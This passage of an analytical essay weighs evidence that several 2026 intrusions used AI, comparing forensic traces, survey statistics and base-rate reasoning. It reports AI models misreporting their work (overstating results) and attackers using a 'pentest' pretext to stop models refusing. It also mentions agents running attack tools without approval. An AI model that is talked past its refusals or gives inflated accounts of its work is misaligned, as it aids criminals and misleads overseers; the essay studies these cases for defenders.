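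CyberScoop also reports evidence that JadePuffer used several models, but its only support is that the agent accessed keys to four companies' AI services. Clark lists those keys among the things the agent searched for on the Langflow machine. An attacker can steal a key without using it, so even in the best-documented ransomware case, the public evidence doesn't identify the model that ran the attack.

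## Other 2026 intrusions judged partly AI-driven from similar traces

Investigators of three other attacks in 2026 found some of the same traces as Bitdefender, such as labelled output, quick changes after failures and scripts written for that attack. Each time they also had evidence Bitdefender lacked: a stretch of the attackers' own typing for comparison, documents from a computer the attacker had used, or an AI attack tool on the attacker's server.

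### An attack on a US retailer that changed overnight

Symantec's *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer*, published on 12 November 2026, describes an intrusion from the same month as the school attack. The attackers controlled the retailer's public web server through a web shell, a small program planted on a website that runs the attacker's commands.

On 22 September the attackers appear to have typed by hand. In 110 actions, with commands averaging about 45 characters, they made three typing errors and corrected each within seconds. Security software stopped every malicious program they tried to run. They launched one blocked program five times in about 20 minutes without changing their approach.

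The next day they sent the same server around 50 scripts in roughly two hours. The median script had more than 500 characters, and none of the scripts contained a typing error. Each ran several checks at once, printed a heading above each result and limited how much text came back. The attackers used no new techniques, but about ten minutes after first querying the retailer's network-monitoring software, they were using one of its components to run commands on a second server.

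Symantec regards the comments in the scripts as the strongest evidence of AI. Several scripts opened with a hypothesis, earlier results and a correction to a previous conclusion. According to one comment, an earlier finding about a server had come through an unreliable connection, so the test had to be repeated from another machine. Like JadePuffer's comments, these would be odd in a person's one-off command. But a model often generates such reasoning before its answer, and it ends up in the script if the attacker copies the whole reply.

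Symantec has high confidence that the attackers used AI and moderate confidence that a person was passing text between the AI tool and the web shell. It could not identify the model.

### What a change within one intrusion can prove

Style is weak evidence in the school case partly because some people write tidy, labelled scripts without AI, and nobody knows how many. In the retailer case, the attackers had typed short commands on the same server a day earlier and misspelled some of them, so a habit of tidy scripting is a poor explanation for the scripts that followed. Network speed and the server's command logging were presumably much the same on both days, so they don't explain the change either.

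Three typing errors in 110 actions of about 45 characters is roughly one error per 1,650 characters. If the 50 scripts averaged 500 characters, someone with that error rate would make about 15 errors typing all 25,000 characters, and would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of making none. But three errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely. At the lowest rate reasonably consistent with them, the typist would make about three errors in the scripts and have roughly a 5% chance of making none. Typing the scripts at five characters a second would also have taken 83 minutes of the two hours, leaving little time to read any results.

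The attackers almost certainly didn't type the scripts straight into the web shell. They could have written them elsewhere and pasted them in, or a more skilled colleague could have taken over after a day of poor results. A change of person would explain the scripts' length, neatness and better results, but it would not so easily explain comments in which the writer reasons about results from this particular network. Those comments also make it unlikely that the attackers used a stock of ready-made scripts.

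The evidence also doesn't show a simple switch from manual work to AI, because Symantec found similar labelled scripts on three of the retailer's database servers on 18 September, four days before the typing errors. Comments then disappeared from the data and returned on 23 September in a different style. Symantec thinks this may mean the attackers used more than one model, but it could equally mean that two people were involved and only one of them liked to use AI.

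It is harder to judge whether a person or an AI agent ran the scripts. Symantec infers that a person was relaying text to and from a chatbot, because the gaps between scripts were never shorter than seven seconds and pauses of two to eight minutes came before changes of strategy. But seven seconds is very little time to copy a result into a chatbot, wait for a 500-character script and paste it back, unless the chatbot had supplied several scripts in one reply. The seven-second minimum could also be the time an agent's model needed to write a script.

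Bitdefender draws the opposite conclusion from similar timing. Baciu takes the timing of the school attacker's retries as a sign of an agentic loop, but by Symantec's reasoning it would fit a person pasting a chatbot's answers at least as well.

The contrast between slow commands and quick retries in the school attack is weaker evidence of AI use than the retailer's contrast, because the work changed along with the pace. Bitdefender could strengthen it by comparing typing errors and command lengths in the slow and quick periods. If a run of corrected misspellings stopped when the quick retries began, that would be better evidence than the timing.

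### Northwave's ransomware case

Northwave investigated a ransomware attack that affected several cloud environments and the victim's own servers. Its responders found more than 50 scripts on those systems, all created within a few hours. Many contained the names and addresses of the victim's machines, and some contained working passwords. People also write such details into scripts, but usually only when the script will save them time. Northwave wondered why a criminal after money would bother with so many scripts when other methods had already succeeded. One possible answer is that a person using a model can produce another script with almost no effort.

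Several scripts had comments calling the work a "pentest", short for penetration test. These comments may have come from a model, since a criminal has no obvious reason to write them himself. Attackers may tell a model that the attack is an authorised test so that it doesn't refuse to help, and the model may then repeat that description in what it writes. The attackers in Anthropic's espionage case used the same pretext. The word is weaker evidence of AI use in a script from a public testing tool, because honest testers use it too.

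The strongest evidence came from a computer the attacker had used during the intrusion. It held reports, apparently generated by Anthropic's Claude, that set out the course of the attack and listed the steps a Claude agent had carried out under the operator's control. An accompanying document described the work as an authorised test under a signed contract. Nobody has reported such direct evidence from the school attack.

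The reports still need checking, because a model can summarize its own work incorrectly, as Claude did when it overstated its results in the espionage case. Northwave's findings on the victim's systems broadly match the reports, since several of the routes into the network had been in use. Northwave says AI executed 95% of the attack but doesn't explain what it counted. The reports didn't cover the final deployment of the ransomware. Northwave suggests the model refused this step or the operator preferred to do it by hand, though the agent may also have done it without writing a report.

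### Microsoft's link to CyberStrikeAI

Writing for Microsoft on 1 December 2026, Maniath and Jasmin (2026) described an attack on an internet provider (*Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems*). According to The Hacker News, the attackers came in through a web application and were querying subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers about seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft recovered. Earlier commands may have left no trace, so the true time could be longer. The attackers planted web shells on three more servers within 13 minutes. When those servers couldn't connect to the outside directly, they built a relay through one that could.

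The behaviour resembles Bitdefender's description of the school attack. After a failure, the attackers changed an account, a port or a route and tried again. They also did much of the work in parallel, collecting data while they spread to other servers. One person working by hand would find that hard, but a team or ordinary scripts could do it.

Network traffic, rather than behaviour, tied the attack to a particular AI tool. The compromised servers were communicating with an address that hosted the control panel of CyberStrikeAI, a platform built for authorised security testing in which AI agents plan and run attacks. Microsoft, quoted by The Hacker News, said the link "doesn't show how each action was performed" or how people and AI divided the work. Someone who has such a platform can still type commands themselves, so even this evidence can't establish how much of the attack the AI carried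 out.

Microsoft also described seven other intrusions, whose victims included governments, retailers and railways. *Attackers use AI to target Linux systems at key firms* (Geller, 2026) calls them "likely AI-enabled". ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) explains that all seven shared numbered task names, a command style and a pattern of failing, fixing the problem and trying again. Microsoft could not connect them to one control panel, operator or campaign. The numbered task names are a useful clue because they suggest that software was assigning the tasks, though it need not have contained a language model. The other two signs are much like Bitdefender's. An AI tool was found in only one of the eight attacks Microsoft described.

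### How common such attacks are

Symantec calls the retailer's case one of dozens of AI-assisted attacks it has investigated since May 2026, most of them in September. It doesn't say how many attacks it investigated in total, so the AI-assisted share is unknown. The jump in September could reflect more use of AI, a few busy groups, or analysts who had learned what to look for. AI use also varies among attackers who share equipment. Symantec found overlapping files and servers in intrusions from July and August, but neither showed any sign of AI.

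Other counts have the same gap. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that used another AI testing framework to speed up their existing work. This shows that the practice has spread, but not how often any of the groups does it. In February, the security company CrowdStrike warned that AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled in a year (Palmer, *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, 2026). That increase alone doesn't show what share of attacks used AI, which could have risen from 1% to 2% or from 30% to 60%.

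*Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one person connected more than ten AI models to attack tools and assigned them tasks through messaging apps, in a case the security company Acronis calls BOSSAI. Several tools ran without requiring approval. One such person could be responsible for many intrusions, so the number of attacks may be a poor guide to how many criminals work this way.

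The highest figure in circulation, 84%, appears in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (October 2026) and comes from a survey by Semperis, which sells protection for Active Directory and similar systems. Semperis questioned 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries. All worked at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families*. The 84% is therefore based on victims' answers rather than investigations of the attacks.

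Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026) says that 84% of attacks "weaponized AI in some way", a category that covers far more than attackers running a model. In the same survey, 40% of respondents reported an AI-based ransomware attack, while 44% of victims said attackers had exploited their own AI agents or systems. An attacker could do the latter without using any AI of his own, for example by tricking a company's chatbot into revealing a password. The two figures add up to 84, but Semperis doesn't say whether it added them to get the total. If it did, no respondent can have reported both kinds of attack, which would be strange unless the survey allowed only one answer.

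The 40% figure is closest to Bitdefender's claim, but even that may include phishing emails written with a chatbot. Sampling error is small, at about two percentage points either way on the 84% figure with 1,200 answers. The larger problem is that respondents could rarely have known whether attackers used AI. Bitdefender couldn't establish that a model was involved even with the schools' logs.

*Ransomware gangs threaten Australian executives & families* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports from the same survey that AI featured in every attack. This must refer to the Australian respondents, because the article gives a figure of 98% for attacks on identity systems, compared with 87% worldwide. AI use is so difficult to detect that a result of 100% is hard to believe unless the question covered almost any contact with AI, which suggests that people answered loosely. Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware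 Report* (2026) found that 65% of victims "confirmed" that AI had made the attack more effective, but this result also depended on what victims believed.

### Why the base rate matters

The base rate is the share of comparable intrusions in which attackers use a model in the way claimed. It matters because the same evidence should persuade an investigator more when the practice is common. The calculation uses odds:

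odds after seeing the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence appears in intrusions that used an AI model than in those that didn't. If the base rate of AI use is 20%, the odds that an intrusion used a model are 1 to 4 before considering the evidence. Evidence with a ratio of 9 raises those odds to 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. The table shows the result for several base rates, and all its inputs are illustrative.

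| Base rate | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 9 | Ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 32% | 98% |
| 20% | 43% | 69% | 99.6% |
| 40% | 67% | 86% | 99.9% |
| 84% | 94% | 98% | 99.98% |

The base rate can determine the conclusion when the evidence is like Bitdefender's, though it hardly matters when the evidence is very strong, such as JadePuffer's response to planted text. Someone who took the 84% from the news as a base rate would be almost convinced that AI was used before reading any of Bitdefender's evidence.

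The base rate has to match the claim being judged. If the claim is that a model wrote some of the school attacker's commands, the relevant base rate is the share of ransomware affiliates who have a model write commands, which may well be high by late 2026. If the claim is that an agentic loop ran the retries, the relevant base rate is the share who let a model issue commands by itself. That share cannot be higher than the first, because everyone in it also has a model write commands.

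Security companies' counts of AI-assisted attacks can't show that labelled output and quick retries are reliable signs of AI if analysts used those signs to identify the attacks. Even a small error rate could also add many false cases to the counts. For example, a company that examined 2,000 intrusions without AI and misjudged 1% of them would report 20 as AI-assisted. Such errors can't explain Northwave's documents or Microsoft's control panel, so cases with that kind of evidence are the safest to count.

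### Which signs recur in the school attack

The table compares the evidence in the four cases. A dash means that the published accounts don't mention the sign.

| Sign | 3AM school attack | US retailer | Northwave's case | Internet provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick changes after failures | Yes, 40 to 101 seconds apart | A workaround within about ten minutes | – | Yes, repeatedly |
| Labelled output | Yes, but no published samples | Yes, with headings | Output that looked machine-generated | – |
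| Revealing comments | – | Yes, with reasoning about earlier results | Yes, mentioning a "pentest" | – |
| Many scripts made for one victim | Numbered versions of one script | Around 50 scripts in two hours | More than 50 scripts in a few hours | Tools revised during the attack |
| Several lines of work at once | – | – | Several routes into the network | Yes |
| Evidence from the attacker's side | – | – | Reports apparently by Claude | A CyberStrikeAI control panel |

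The school attack shows tidy output, saved versions and quick retries, which are the signs a careful person could most easily produce. It lacks material from the attacker's side and comments containing reasoning about earlier results, the two signs hardest to explain without a model. The mistaken call to the Veeam software is its only sign not found in the other three intrusions.

The missing comments are weak evidence against AI use, because a single command has little room for them and an attacker can tell a model to leave them out. In the retailer's case, they disappeared for several days. But the school attacker saved several versions of a script, where such comments would normally appear. If Bitdefender has found any, publishing one would support its case more than the existing list of signs does.

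### Whether analysts see what they expect

An analyst who expects AI can read an ambiguous trace, such as a repeated command, as a sign of it. When the retailer's attackers ran the same blocked program five times, Symantec treated the repetition as part of the manual phase. But Baciu attributes to a model a sequence in which the school attacker repeated a failed command unchanged after 41 seconds. Both may be right, since the surrounding commands differed, but repetition alone isn't evidence for either explanation if it fits both.

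Analysts' expectations had also changed by September 2026. When the 3AM attacker of 2025 tried three ways to remove the same obstacle, Sophos did not suggest that AI was involved. After a summer of reports about JadePuffer and similar cases, an analyst who saw the same behaviour would at least have considered it. The later analysts may still be right, because criminals' habits had changed too. They also don't attribute every intrusion to AI, as Symantec's two earlier cases show.

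Security companies could test how often methods like Bitdefender's wrongly attribute an intrusion to AI. They could mix logs of intrusions from before 2022, when criminals had no capable chatbots, with recordings of AI agents and of people using chatbots on test networks. They would remove dates and other clues to each log's origin, then have analysts sort the logs without knowing their source. The share of old intrusions that the analysts attributed to AI would be a direct estimate of the false alarm rate.
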